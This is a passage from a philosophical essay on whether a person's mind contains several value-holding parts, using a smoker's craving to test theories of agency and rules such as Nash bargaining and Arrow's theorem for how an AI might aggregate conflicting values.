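Sotala thinks people fail to change a habit when some of their subsystems are not convinced that changing it is a good idea. Every cigarette the smoker has had on the terrace was pleasant, while she knows about the damage mainly from other people. Some of her subsystems may trust the direct experience more. If so, her parts disagree about the evidence but may value the same things.

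Her craving could also be a firefighter. Suppose she was often left out as a child, and standing alone while her friends smoke outside brings that feeling back until she lights up. The craving would then be for company, not nicotine. The gum that seemed to be worth 6 to the craving part would be worth almost nothing to it, while a friend who stayed inside with her might be worth nearly as much as the cigarette. The assistant that put gum in her bag would have misunderstood the craving.

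Protective parts can also accumulate. Sotala imagines a man called Eric who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe, so one part of him agrees to everything. This leaves him no time for himself, so a second part starts keeping him away from people who might ask for something. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse. An AI that counted the third part's aim among Eric's values would help keep him depressed.

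A firefighter can also succeed without making anyone safer, because its job is to stop the feeling of alarm. Sotala's robot, frightened of the stove, gets stuck looking at pictures of other robots, which do nothing about the stove but are absorbing enough to drive out the fear.

### From stored beliefs to strategists

These examples use the word "part" for very different things. In a summary for the Alignment Forum, Sotala allows that subagents may act independently or may be passive sets of beliefs that a single system uses one at a time. MacIver (2021), in *My conception of parts work*, describes something in between, a "stuck mode", which is a bundle of emotional reactions that feels like a separate entity. The smoker's craving could be any of the following:

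| Kind of part | What happens on the terrace | What might stop her smoking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A set of beliefs | She thinks of past evenings and forgets her reasons for quitting | A reminder of those reasons |
| A stuck mode | Feeling left out brings back a whole mood in which she smokes | Anything that lifts the mood |
| A learned rule | The sight of a lighter triggers the action | Sitting where she can't see one |
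| A bidder | A system that predicts pleasure pushes for a cigarette | Cigarettes that stop being pleasant |
| A strategist | On Monday it got her to accept the invitation, expecting Friday's cigarette | A bargain, or a plan it doesn't foresee |

Only the strategist needs a model of the other parts, and other behavior is easily mistaken for strategy. The subagents in Sotala's model have no access to each other, only to what reaches the workspace. The manager that votes for dinner, though it looks cunning, has only learned that this vote tends to be followed by less poking. Minsky's trick with Professor Challenger could likewise have begun as a daydream that happened to keep him awake. A strategist would change its approach as soon as it had reason to expect a different response, without first having to fail.

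In *My current take on Internal Family Systems “parts”* (2022), Sotala describes parts as clusters of beliefs, emotions and values that become active at different times. He calls the idea of parts "more than just metaphorical", but doesn't think they are "full-blown subminds". Some parts may contain something like a snapshot of the brain's state when the person first learned a reaction. If someone learned the reaction at six, talking to the part is, in a sense, talking to a six-year-old.

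Judged by a snapshot, the silent craving would be in the smoker's brain all week, even though it would do nothing until a cue brought it back, just as a recipe in a drawer has no effect on what anyone eats until someone takes it out.

### What the trials measured

Trials so far don't show that Internal Family Systems (IFS), in which therapists talk to a person's parts, works better than other therapies. Even if they did, that wouldn't settle whether the parts exist.

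The first randomised trial in this group, Shadick, Sowell and colleagues' *A randomized controlled trial of an internal family systems-based psychotherapeutic intervention* (2013), gave 39 patients with arthritis nine months of IFS and mailed educational material to another 40. At the end of treatment, the IFS group had less pain and better physical function. A year later, its members still reported less joint pain and fewer depressive symptoms, but neither their anxiety nor the disease itself showed lasting improvement. Nine months of therapy involves far more attention than a few mailings, so the difference may have had little to do with parts. Schwartz was also one of the researchers.

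*The Efficacy of Internal Family Systems Therapy in the Treatment of Depression* (2017) used a stronger comparison, randomly assigning 37 female college students to IFS or to an established treatment (cognitive behavioural therapy or interpersonal therapy). Depression declined in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

The most recent trial, reported in *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment* (Joss, Comeau and colleagues, 2026), divided 60 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) equally between IFS and a programme of nature-based stress reduction. Both groups had 16 weekly group sessions and eight individual ones. Symptoms fell substantially in both groups, again with no significant difference between them, although the IFS patients attended more sessions and were more satisfied. According to the IFS Institute's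 *New Research Milestone*, the institute's non-profit partner funded the trial, and the research team worked independently.

According to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah, the nature programme was an "attention placebo", meant to match the attention patients received. IFS didn't measurably outperform it on PTSD symptoms. But with 30 people in each group, a difference must be at least about 0.7 standard deviations for a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so this one could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The trial also had no untreated group, so some of the improvement in both groups may have come with time.

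There is even less evidence for people like the smoker. In *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention*, Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues (2025) treated ten adults with both PTSD and a substance use disorder, mainly to find out whether the programme was practical and acceptable. The study had no comparison group.

Even if a larger trial found that IFS beats everything else, the benefit could come from something that doesn't require parts. In *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems in the treatment of posttraumatic stress*, Ally, Veltz and colleagues (2026) followed 30 patients and found that PTSD symptoms fell most in those who became more self-compassionate and better at stepping back from their thoughts. Mindfulness training also aims at these changes, without asking anyone to talk to a part. The study had no control group, and the researchers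 say they can't attribute the improvement to the therapy.

Sotala thinks that IFS works better when people treat their parts as real people, even if they aren't. Imagining a lonely six-year-old and feeling compassion for the child may alter a painful memory whether or not the brain contains a child-like agent. Similarly, a trial in which IFS failed wouldn't show that the parts don't exist, since a therapist could be right about them and still not know how to help.

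### An agent inside the agent

If we say the smoker lights up because a part of her wants a cigarette, we have explained a person who wants a cigarette by putting a smaller person inside her, and we then have to explain the smaller person. This is the *homunculus* objection, from the Latin for "little man".

The usual reply is that parts can explain a person if they are simpler than the person. Minsky's tower builder needs no inner builder, only processes that find, grasp and place blocks. Sotala gives a similar account of a case from an IFS book, in which a client had a "confuser" part that distracted them from unpleasant thoughts. He supposes that some brain systems register discomfort and others try to avoid it. At some point the client happened to become confused and the discomfort faded, so a learning system stored whatever had caused the confusion and could repeat it later, without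 any part wanting the client to be confused.

The planner in Sotala's robot is harder to break down into simpler parts, because it does something close to rational planning. But model-based planning is also built from simple steps, so the reply works as an explanation of behaviour.

Explaining the confuser reduces it to a rule for relieving discomfort. Nobody needs to negotiate with a rule, so this leaves an AI less to count as a value. The planner still has goals in the sense that describing it as having goals helps explain what it does. But the more of a part's behavior simple rules explain, the weaker the case for treating that part as someone with interests of its own.

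Sotala's *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind* (2019) calls the idea that people are agents a "leaky abstraction", a simplification that usually works but sometimes fails to predict what they do. Treating a person's parts as agents is probably a leaky abstraction too. Saying "the craving wants a cigarette" is useful only if it helps predict something beyond the smoker's past choices, such as that she will lose interest once a friend sits down next to her.

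### Parts that appear on request

A therapist who asks a client to find a part, picture it and speak for it may be helping to create it. In *Trauma's New Look*, McAllen (2025) describes telling Schwartz in an interview that she was sceptical of his approach. He asked her to focus on the scepticism, and the interview turned into a therapy session. If even doubt about the method can become material for therapy, a client's success in finding parts is weak evidence that the parts existed beforehand.

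People with addictions seem especially ready to describe a separate voice. Sotala quotes, at second hand, a person on the radio programme *This American Life* who called theirs Stan, "the guy who tells me to smoke", though the producers had asked people to personify their addictions. He adds that some novelists experience their characters as real people who talk to them in the supermarket, so a vivid inner voice doesn't have to come from a separate agent. His own parts feel more like bodily sensations and "shards of desire".

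Suggestion can harm clients as well as mislead them. Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene (2024), in *Internal Family Systems*, warn that encouraging people to split themselves into parts could disorganise those who already struggle to tell what is real, and note that former clients have sued IFS practitioners over false memories. DB Recovery Resources' *Internal Family Systems therapy* (2026) summarises a Vox article in which the journalist Sigal Samuel and the psychiatrist Carl Erik Fisher discuss how the therapy might "epistemically harm" clients, that is, harm them as knowers.

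An AI that interviewed the smoker's parts would run the same risk. If it asked her every week what her craving wanted, she might start to attribute opinions to the craving, and the AI would then record values that its own questions had produced.

Suggestion can't have created the smoker's conflict, though, because she resolved to quit and then smoked before anyone asked her about parts. It could have led her to attribute a name, an age and opinions to the craving.

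The number of parts also depends on who counts them. Some versions of IFS merge managers and firefighters into "protectors". MacIver holds that the Self is a part, which Schwartz denies. Schwartz has noted that people whose parts get on well tend to feel like a single person, so self-reports may reflect the amount of conflict between parts more than their number.

In Sotala's voting model, two subagents with three votes each that always submit the same thing have exactly the same effect as one subagent with six votes. No one could distinguish the two cases using only the smoker's behaviour and the contents of her workspace. An AI with a causal model of her brain might be able to tell them apart by working out what would happen if one subagent were disabled.

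### What would make a part a holder of values

A brain-reading method would first have to find the part without asking the smoker to look for it, and show that the part does more than replay a stored reaction. A pattern that is active when she craves a cigarette would not be enough. The part should be able to rank unfamiliar options, such as a new kind of gum, and find another way to reach its goal when the usual way is blocked.

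The part would also have to keep its goal once it had accurate information, which is the same test applied to habit and planning. The theory behind IFS suggests that many of the parts it describes would fail this test. Managers and firefighters are supposed to relax once they learn that the danger has passed. If they do, their demands rested on an outdated forecast, and they wanted the person to be safe all along, which the planner presumably wants too.

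It is hard to tell whether therapy has corrected a part's belief or replaced its value. Suppose a client imagines comforting their six-year-old self. If the part learns that the client is now an adult who can cope, it has learned something true. But nobody actually comforted the child, and if the part gives up its demand because of the imagined comfort, the therapy may have changed what the part wants without correcting a false belief.

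For the smoker, the AI could begin with what she already has reason to believe. Suppose she learns that two of her friends have quit and will sit inside with her on Friday. If the craving fades, it was probably about company. But suppose she sits with them, wearing a nicotine patch and fully aware of the risks, and part of her still looks for an excuse to go outside and smoke. Then the AI has a much better reason to attribute to that part its own values.

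## The case for one agent: deliberation and endorsement

The smoker might still be one agent even if her craving had values of its own. A company can sign a contract even when its departments have rival aims. Several philosophers argue that a person is one agent because of how she decides, however many parts her mind has.

### One body and one life

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time. He compares a person to a nation, which is nothing more than its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Korsgaard grants Parfit's view for the sake of argument, but replies that people still have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent.

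One reason to treat a person as one agent is that a person has only one body to act with. Korsgaard asks readers to imagine that the two halves of their brain disagree and each sends its own orders to the limbs. Unless the halves agree, neither gets anything done. Something like this happened to a split-brain patient who tried to hug his wife with one hand and shoved her away with the other.

Deliberation gives another reason to treat a person as one agent. Even if the smoker always acts on her strongest desire, she can't make a decision by waiting to see which one that is. She has to ask which desire she has reason to act on, as though she were something over and above all of them. The strength of her craving may count as a reason, for instance because resisting it would spoil her evening, but acting for that reason is different from just acting on whichever desire is strongest. Korsgaard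 concludes that anyone who deliberates has to identify with some principle or way of choosing, and that doing so unifies them.

Korsgaard extends this argument over time, because most of the things people care about take time. Quitting smoking takes longer than a minute, so when the smoker resolves on Monday to quit, she is already relying on whoever will be on the terrace on Friday. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." She would therefore reject Ainslie's picture of a present self that has its own interests and needs a reason to cooperate with later selves.

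The argument from the body does not establish that a person has only one set of values. A single body restricts a person to one course of action at a time, but several agents sharing that body could meet this restriction with any working interaction rule. Two people who share a car, for example, can take turns choosing where to go without ever agreeing on a destination. The smoker's two parts take turns in much the same way, and the cue determines which one acts. She could therefore have two sets of values even though her limbs never receive contradictory commands.

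Following Kant, Korsgaard distinguishes two standpoints. People explain and predict behaviour from the theoretical standpoint, and justify and choose it from the practical one. The unity she defends belongs to the practical standpoint, and she doesn't claim to have discovered anything about the brain. If an AI scanned the smoker's brain and found two competing systems, that wouldn't refute her argument, but her argument gives the AI no reason to expect only one.

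She thinks a person is more like a state than a nation, because a state exists only once people have adopted a way of resolving conflicts and making decisions together. People who share a territory badly need a state, and she thinks the psychological functions in one body need unity even more. But some territories go for years without a working state, and a brain could go for years without unity too.

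The comparison suggests that an AI should look for a settled way of weighing desires whose results usually govern what the person does. If the smoker has one, that is a fact about her brain as well as about how she sees herself. It may also be a matter of degree, because the procedure could fail on Fridays and work on other days. Not everyone accepts Korsgaard's separation of the practical question from the metaphysical one. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, argues that Kantian replies to Parfit fail.

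### Agents smaller and larger than a person

Korsgaard accepts that there are "agents of different sizes", including groups, but holds that with present technology the human body is the basic unit of action. Rovane (2017), in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, denies that the body has this special status. On her account, an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to *overall rational unity*, that is, to working out what would be best in light of everything the agent believes and values. This involves resolving contradictions, accepting the implications of one's beliefs and ranking options without cycles. People who fail to do these things can still have the commitment, as long as they criticise themselves for failing.

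People make these commitments because their projects require them. A career may require someone's whole life to be coherent, but other projects require less coherence. In *Group Agency and Individualism*, Rovane (2014) imagines a student who lives in a traditional immigrant home in New York and attends an elite public high school. She may literally deliberate from one point of view at home and from another at school. The two points of view would share many beliefs, but that would not make them one, since any two people also share many beliefs.

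Other projects require several people. When Columbia's philosophy department reviewed its PhD requirements, Rovane personally opposed having any beyond the dissertation. But in the department's deliberations, she had to help weigh everything her colleagues had raised, such as whether a foreign language requirement was worth having if it demanded only low proficiency. She holds that this thinking belonged to the department, an agent in its own right, and that the rest of her thinking belonged to an agent slightly smaller than a human being.

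The student is a more convincing example than the department. Rovane says she could coherently take part in the department because she could believe it was better for the department to exist and reason together than not. That looks like a judgement by an agent who is a whole person and who decides to lend her abilities to a meeting. The student may have no overall view from which to judge her two lives.

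Rovane also answers Korsgaard's argument about the body. Coordinated movement requires a good deal of unity in the brain, but not a single point of view from which to deliberate. Other animals have that unity too, and split-brain patients soon recover it without considering whether it is worth the effort.

By Rovane's standard, the smoker's craving is almost certainly not an agent, because it doesn't weigh considerations or reproach itself for inconsistency. But the smoker could be a different agent on Fridays than on Mondays if, with her friends, she has a separate project of always being up for a late night and regards her reasons for quitting as someone else's concern. If instead she is embarrassed to smoke and has an excuse ready, she still regards Monday's reasons as her own, and she is one agent failing to do what she thinks best.

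Rovane's test is stricter than the usual definition of an agent as a system whose beliefs and goals explain its behaviour. A dog meets the usual definition but has no commitment to rational unity, and an AI looking after the dog should still care what the dog wants. So even if the craving fails Rovane's test, its wishes might still count.

### The unwilling addict

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) offers a more direct reason to discount the craving. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. The kind that matters most to him is a *second-order volition*, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. People can want to have a desire without wanting it to move them. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand them better,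 without wanting to take it.

Frankfurt describes three addicts with the same physical condition and the same irresistible craving:

- The *unwilling addict* hates the addiction and always fights it, but always loses.
- The *willing addict* is delighted to be addicted, and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade.
- The *wanton addict* may have conflicting desires, but doesn't care which of them wins. Frankfurt thinks that all non-human animals and very young children are wantons.

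The unwilling addict's desire to take the drug and his desire to abstain are both literally his. But because he wants the desire to abstain to prevail, he makes it more truly his own and distances himself from the other. He can therefore meaningfully claim that the force moving him to take the drug isn't his.

If the smoker, like the unwilling addict, doesn't endorse her craving, it doesn't count toward her values. Her values are then those of the planning part, with 10 for abstaining, 7 for gum and 0 for smoking, and her assistant doesn't need to look for a compromise. If she were a willing smoker with the same craving, the assistant should make sure she had cigarettes. An AI that measured only the strength of the craving couldn't distinguish between the two cases.

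*Free Agency* (Watson 1975) gives two examples that make it hard to insist that every desire should count. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. A squash player suffering a humiliating defeat wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any reason to do it. An aggregation rule that gave every desire some weight would treat the mother's urge as a small point in favour of drowning the child.

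A desire that doesn't count as part of what someone values can still affect what is best for her, because leaving it unsatisfied may hurt. Watson points out that this is a reason to get rid of the desire, not to value its object. Suppose that abstaining on the terrace causes the smoker 5 units of discomfort, and that gum reduces this to 1. Abstaining is then worth 10 − 5 = 5 and gum is worth 7 − 1 = 6. Gum can therefore be the best choice on the terrace even if satisfying the craving has no value in itself. At the cinema, if nothing sets off the craving, she can abstain and get the full 10.

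Ku's method gives higher-order preferences a similar role. Ku has written that people's conscious desires and first-order views don't matter much unless they are endorsed by the standards people implicitly appeal to when reflecting. But Frankfurt's account concerns what a person wants to want now, which he allows she may have formed capriciously, while Ku's concerns what she would come to value if she made better decisions by her own standards. If the smoker wants to lose her craving only because her sister shamed her, Frankfurt would accept that wish, but many of the future selves in Ku's parliament might have dropped it.

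### Whose endorsement is it?

The smoker's wish not to want cigarettes is also a product of her brain, and perhaps only of the planning part. If so, "she endorses abstaining" means that the planning part endorses itself, and the craving part might do the same if it could form such a wish. The planning part may just produce most of what she says. That would be weak evidence that it represents her as a whole, because split-brain patients fluently explained choices that their speaking hemisphere hadn't made.

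Watson describes a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and so gives them no weight. He contrasts this man with someone who chooses celibacy but believes it means giving up something of value. An AI that relied on what the first man endorses would help him suppress his desires, though many people would say the problem is his belief about them.

Rovane gives a milder example from her own life. She never wants to attend political rallies, but she has sometimes wanted to have that desire and to act on it. On reflection, she concludes that she ought not to go, because she has an aversion to crowds and there are other worthwhile kinds of political activity. The higher-order wish is the one that deserves her criticism, so a preference doesn't gain authority just by being about another preference.

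A defender of endorsement could reply that endorsement counts only if the person reached it in the right way. Korsgaard holds that desires you have arrived at or endorsed are "more truly your own" than those that have persisted unexamined since childhood. Rovane requires a judgement that takes into account everything the person values. If the man absorbed his view of sex as a child and has never asked whether it is true, his rejection of his desires fails Korsgaard's condition. It also fails Rovane's if he values closeness to another person and did not consider that in his judgement.

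An AI could also check whether the smoker still endorses quitting when another part of her is in control. If she holds a lit cigarette on the terrace and still wishes she didn't want it, her endorsement doesn't depend on the planning part being in control. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would pass this test, since he hates his addiction even as he gives in to it. But if she sincerely thinks on Friday that quitting was a silly fad, and on Saturday that it matters more than anything, her endorsement depends on which part is in control, and the AI shouldn't present Saturday's view as that of the whole person.

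### Conflict and regress at higher levels

Higher-order preferences can also conflict with each other. The smoker might want to be free of her craving but want to be someone who doesn't fret about her health. Frankfurt accepts that this happens. If she can't resolve the conflict, she has no preference about which desire prevails, and she may be unable to act or may feel like a bystander to her own actions. The AI then can't use endorsement to choose between her desires, much as incomplete preferences leave some options unranked.

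If a higher-order criterion loses out, Ku would treat it as a reason overruled by other criteria. This works if the rest of her criteria favour one side. If they are evenly divided, the AI has to decide again, at a higher level, whether she has one set of values or several.

Pomona College's teaching notes on Frankfurt begin with a reluctant smoker and raise the question of why anyone should stop at second-order desires. If a desire isn't truly the smoker's own until she endorses it, it seems she must also endorse the endorsement, and so on without end. Frankfurt answers that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. For example, someone who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on their work has decided that no further question remains.

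Frankfurt later compared this decision to rechecking a calculation. Someone who works out that 17 × 24 is 408, and gets 408 again when she checks, can reasonably stop because she expects any further check to give the same result. An AI could likewise consider a higher level only if doing so might change the answer.

But a person who has learned part of the multiplication table wrongly will get the same wrong answer every time she checks. Decisiveness has the same weakness, since fanatics have no reservations either. Watson and Rovane avoid the regress by not relying on levels of desire. Watson appeals to what a person judges to be worthwhile, which doesn't require a desire about a desire. Rovane puts preferences of every order into the same deliberation.

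Their account of what people value seems better, but it is harder to turn into a specification. A program can recognise a higher-order preference by its form, because it is a preference about another preference. To recognise a judgement that something is worthwhile, the program has to identify which brain states count as thinking something good. This raises the problem of the sign flip again, which is hard to rule out even with a scan of the whole brain.

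### Three judges and one court

So far, the case for one agent has relied on the smoker siding with one desire against another. Work on groups suggests that a whole can be an agent even when its members still disagree. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, the philosopher Philip Pettit discusses three judges who must decide whether to grant a retrial. The law requires a retrial if the original trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess.

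| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority rejects each of the two possible grounds for a retrial, and a majority still votes to grant one. Pettit calls this kind of conflict the *discursive dilemma*. It isn't limited to unusual cases or to majority voting. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2001) proved, roughly, that any procedure that treats all members alike and all questions alike will turn some combination of consistent individual views into an inconsistent or incomplete group view.

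A court can escape the dilemma by voting only on the grounds and deriving the verdict from the results. It then refuses the retrial, even though two of its three judges favour one. List and Pettit hold that a group that keeps its judgements consistent in ways like this can be an agent in its own right. The judges' votes on the two grounds still determine the court's verdict, but counting their individual verdicts would not reveal it.

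The smoker's parts could face the same dilemma. Suppose three of them agree that she should accept Friday's invitation if her friends would miss her and she could get through the evening without smoking, but not otherwise. One part believes both, another believes only that her friends would miss her, and the third believes only that she could get through the evening. A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also thinks she should stay home. An AI that followed the majority's conclusion would decline the invitation, while one that followed the majority's view on each condition would accept it.

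Rovane thinks that voting on reasons is still not enough, because members who vote the same way may do so on different grounds. Her model is the Manhattan Project. The general in charge wanted to isolate the teams from each other for security, but Robert Oppenheimer insisted that they share their results. He also told the scientists to use joint meetings to pool what they knew and work out together what it implied, rather than come with conclusions they meant to defend.

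A person's deliberation could work in the same way. The smoker's craving might draw her attention to something true, such as that the ten minutes outside with her friends are the best part of her week. She could weigh this fact along with everything else when deciding whether to smoke, without giving the craving itself any weight. If she merely disowned the craving, she might never notice this fact, and an AI that relied on her endorsement might miss it too.

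### Whether there must be one answer

These arguments are compatible with more than one answer to the question "one agent or several?" The court is one agent, but its three judges are also agents, and someone predicting how the court will rule needs to know about them. Similarly, an AI predicting whether the smoker will smoke on Friday may need to model her parts and their interaction rule, even if she is one agent.

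To decide whose values to serve, the AI needs to know whether the smoker has a way of weighing her desires that she stands by even when the craving controls her behavior. If she does, the AI should treat her as one agent and the craving as something she has to deal with. If she doesn't, there may be no view that she holds as a whole person, and the AI will need an aggregation rule. Ku's specification, which assigns one decision algorithm to each brain, suits the unified smoker. It could also describe the divided one, but she wouldn't have settled on the single set of values it gave her.

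The answer may also change, because Korsgaard and Rovane both regard unity as something people achieve. The smoker's resolution to quit is partly an attempt to achieve it. An assistant that bargained with her craving every week might help keep the craving going as a separate party, whereas one that took her resolution seriously and treated her as a single agent might help her become one. The assistant therefore has a reason to start by treating the resolution as hers, as long as it also asks her on Fridays.

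## Rules for combining the subagents' values

If the smoker has no way of weighing her desires that she endorses on both Fridays and Mondays, her assistant needs an aggregation rule to combine her two sets of values into one. It could copy her brain's interaction rule and let the cue determine which part's values to follow. But if friends light up on half her occasions, taking turns gives each part an average of 5, while choosing gum every time gives one part 7 and the other 6.

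Economists and philosophers have devised many rules for combining different people's wishes. Several of these rules select gum when applied to the smoker's two parts, but they require different information about the parts and give different answers when the numbers change.

### Adding up utilities

The simplest rule multiplies each part's utility by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights, gum scores 7 + 6 = 13, while abstaining and smoking score 10 each. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that the combination must take this form if it meets a few conditions. Each part's preferences and the combined preferences must fit utility functions, and the combination must be indifferent between two gambles whenever all the parts are.

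To see why, suppose a plan's combined score depends only on each part's expected utility from it. For each part, the expected utility of a coin flip between abstaining and smoking is the average of the two options' expected utilities. If the combined preferences fit a utility function, the flip's combined score must also be the average of the two options' combined scores. Only a weighted sum (plus perhaps a constant) has this property for every possible gamble.

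Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, and neither do the parts' preferences. As *zero utils why utility wants to be additive* explains, the scale of a utility function is arbitrary if the function only describes how an agent acts. Doubling all the craving part's numbers leaves its preferences unchanged, but the sums become 10 for abstaining, 19 for gum and 20 for smoking. Gum wins only if the craving part's weight is between 0.5 and 1.75 times the planning part's. Below that range, the assistant should help her abstain, and above it, the assistant should buy her cigarettes.

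### Bargaining over gains

Multiplying instead of adding avoids the problem of scale. The mathematician John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution measures each part's gain over a starting point and picks the option with the largest product of gains. If each part's worst option counts as zero, the two rules compare as follows:

| Option | Sum | Sum, craving doubled | Product | Product, craving doubled |
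| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstain | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Nicotine gum | 13 | 19 | 42 | 84 |
| Smoke | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling one part's numbers doubles every product, so it can't change which option has the largest product. Gum also has a larger product than any gamble among the three options.

The result does depend on the starting point. Suppose the bar bans smoking, and the assistant again counts each part's worst remaining option as zero. The planning part's worst option is now gum, at 7. Abstaining gives the parts gains of 3 and 0, and gum gives them 0 and 6, so both products are zero. The largest product comes from flipping a coin between the two, which gives average gains of 1.5 and 3. A ban on cigarettes would therefore halve the amount of gum she chews, which makes little sense.

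Nash's own starting point was whatever the parties would get if they failed to agree. Without an agreement, the smoker's parts go back to taking turns, and each averages 5. From that starting point, the solution is about 98% gum and 2% smoking. But if her friends light up on 80% of her occasions, the planning part averages 2 without an agreement and the craving part averages 8. The solution then has her smoke about 61% of the time and chew gum the rest. The craving part gets a better deal because it already wins more often, so the solution again depends on the interaction rule. Anything that exposed her to more lit cigarettes would therefore also change what the assistant thinks is good for her.

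The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, from 1975, gives each part the same share of the most it could possibly gain. With worst options at zero, each part's maximum is 10. If she smokes with probability *t* and otherwise chews gum, the planning part gets 7 − 7*t* on average and the craving part gets 6 + 4*t*. These are equal when *t* is 1/11, so she chews gum about 91% of the time and smokes about 9%, and each part gets about 6.36 on average. Doubling the craving part's numbers doubles both what it gets and the most it could get, so the mixture stays the same.

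In practice, this would mean smoking a cigarette on about every eleventh occasion, which might be enough to sustain the addiction, an effect that neither column of utilities includes. The rule depends on an accurate description of the options, and smoking one time in eleven for years may need to be evaluated as a separate option rather than treated as nearly the same as always choosing gum.

### Drawing lots

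Under a *random ballot*, the assistant picks one part at random and does what that part likes best. If the two parts have equal chances, each gets 5 on average, just as under the brain's own rule. Both would do better with gum, so both have a reason to agree on gum before the draw.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) builds a decision rule around this motive, for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is. The delegates negotiate and then vote, expecting each option to win with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Nick Bostrom had suggested such a parliament in 2006. Its delegates could represent the smoker's current parts, whereas those in Ku's parliament represent possible future selves.

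Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare matters, which favours the pork pie. She gives 30% to the view that pigs matter but clams don't, 10% to the view that both matter, and 20% to a ban on eating pork. If she follows the likeliest view, she eats the pie. If she picks the option most likely to be permissible, she eats linguine with clams, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on lentil curry, which few would rank first but none strongly opposes.

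Suppose the planning part has 60 delegates out of 100 and the craving part has 40. Without a deal, the planning part expects 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the craving part expects 4. Gum gives them 7 and 6, so they should all vote for it. Gum is better for both parts whenever the planning part has between 40% and 70% of the seats. This wide range is reassuring when nobody knows how many seats each part should have. But wanting to compromise doesn't determine which compromise they reach, because mixing gum with a little smoking would also be better for both parts than the lottery.

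An actual lottery would sometimes select an option that few delegates support. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest letting the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, then choosing whichever option has the most votes. If the planning part's 60 delegates knew that the most votes would win, they would have no reason to compromise. Deceiving real politicians wouldn't work for long, but an AI that only simulates the negotiation can stipulate what the delegates believe.

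Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can reach compromises that a weighted sum can't. Suppose gum were worth only 4 to each part. No weights would then make it the best option, because either abstaining or smoking would always have a higher sum. But their own voting method wouldn't choose gum either. With equal seats, each part expects 5 from the lottery and has no reason to accept 4. With unequal seats, the part with more seats still expects more than 4. Delegates would accept gum only if they disliked risk for its own sake.

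The outcome also depends on how many choices each vote covers. Suppose one Friday is a friend's birthday, and the next is the night before a race the smoker has trained for. Getting its way is worth 10 to the craving part on the birthday and 2 before the race, while for the planning part it is worth 2 on the birthday and 10 before the race. If the parts draw lots separately each week, each expects half of 12, or 6. If they decide both Fridays together, the craving part can have the birthday in exchange for the night before the race, and each gets 10. Newberry and Ord note that a single vote on every choice in a person's life would capture all such trades, but nobody could work out the result.

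### Arrow's theorem in one head

All the rules so far except the random ballot use the size of the parts' utilities. An AI might find only rankings, and then it faces a famous result by the economist Kenneth Arrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions on a rule for combining rankings:

- The rule works for every combination of rankings the members could have.
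- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every member strictly prefers one option to another, the combined ranking agrees.
- No member is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.
- How the rule ranks two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles, as it did for the smoker with three parts. Suppose those are a planning part, a part that dreads the discomfort of withdrawal, and a sociable part that likes to smoke with the others and finds gum embarrassing. They might grade the options like this:

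| Option | Planning part | Comfort part | Sociable part | Middle grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstain | Good | Terrible | Poor | Poor |
| Nicotine gum | Acceptable | Good | Terrible | Acceptable |
| Smoke | Terrible | Poor | Good | Poor |

A majority of the parts again prefers abstaining to gum, gum to smoking, and smoking to abstaining. If the assistant has the parts vote on two options and then on the winner against the third, the result depends on which pair they vote on first. She smokes if the first vote is between abstaining and gum, abstains if it is between gum and smoking, and chews gum if it is between smoking and abstaining.

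The mathematician Kenneth May thought that real people have cycles of this kind. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he argued that utility theory can't even approximately describe many of people's economic preferences, because preferences that rest on numerous criteria tend to form cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, describe May's experiment, in which 62 college students chose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. A was very intelligent, plain and well off. B was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and C was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each on two of the three qualities. Seventeen students chose in a cycle, all in the direction that majority voting among the qualities would produce.

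Mistakes could also produce that agreement. Of the 45 students who didn't choose in a cycle, 21 ranked the candidates by intelligence, as A, B, C. Someone with that ranking who slips once, by choosing C over A, produces the cycle May found. The opposite cycle would take two slips. Repeating the choices helps to separate mistakes from real cycles. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008) did this with gambles in *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty* and found that very few people repeated a cyclic pattern. The question isn't quite settled, since *Testing Transitivity* (2021) mentions a 2018 experiment by Butler and Pogrebna that appeared to find systematic cycles.

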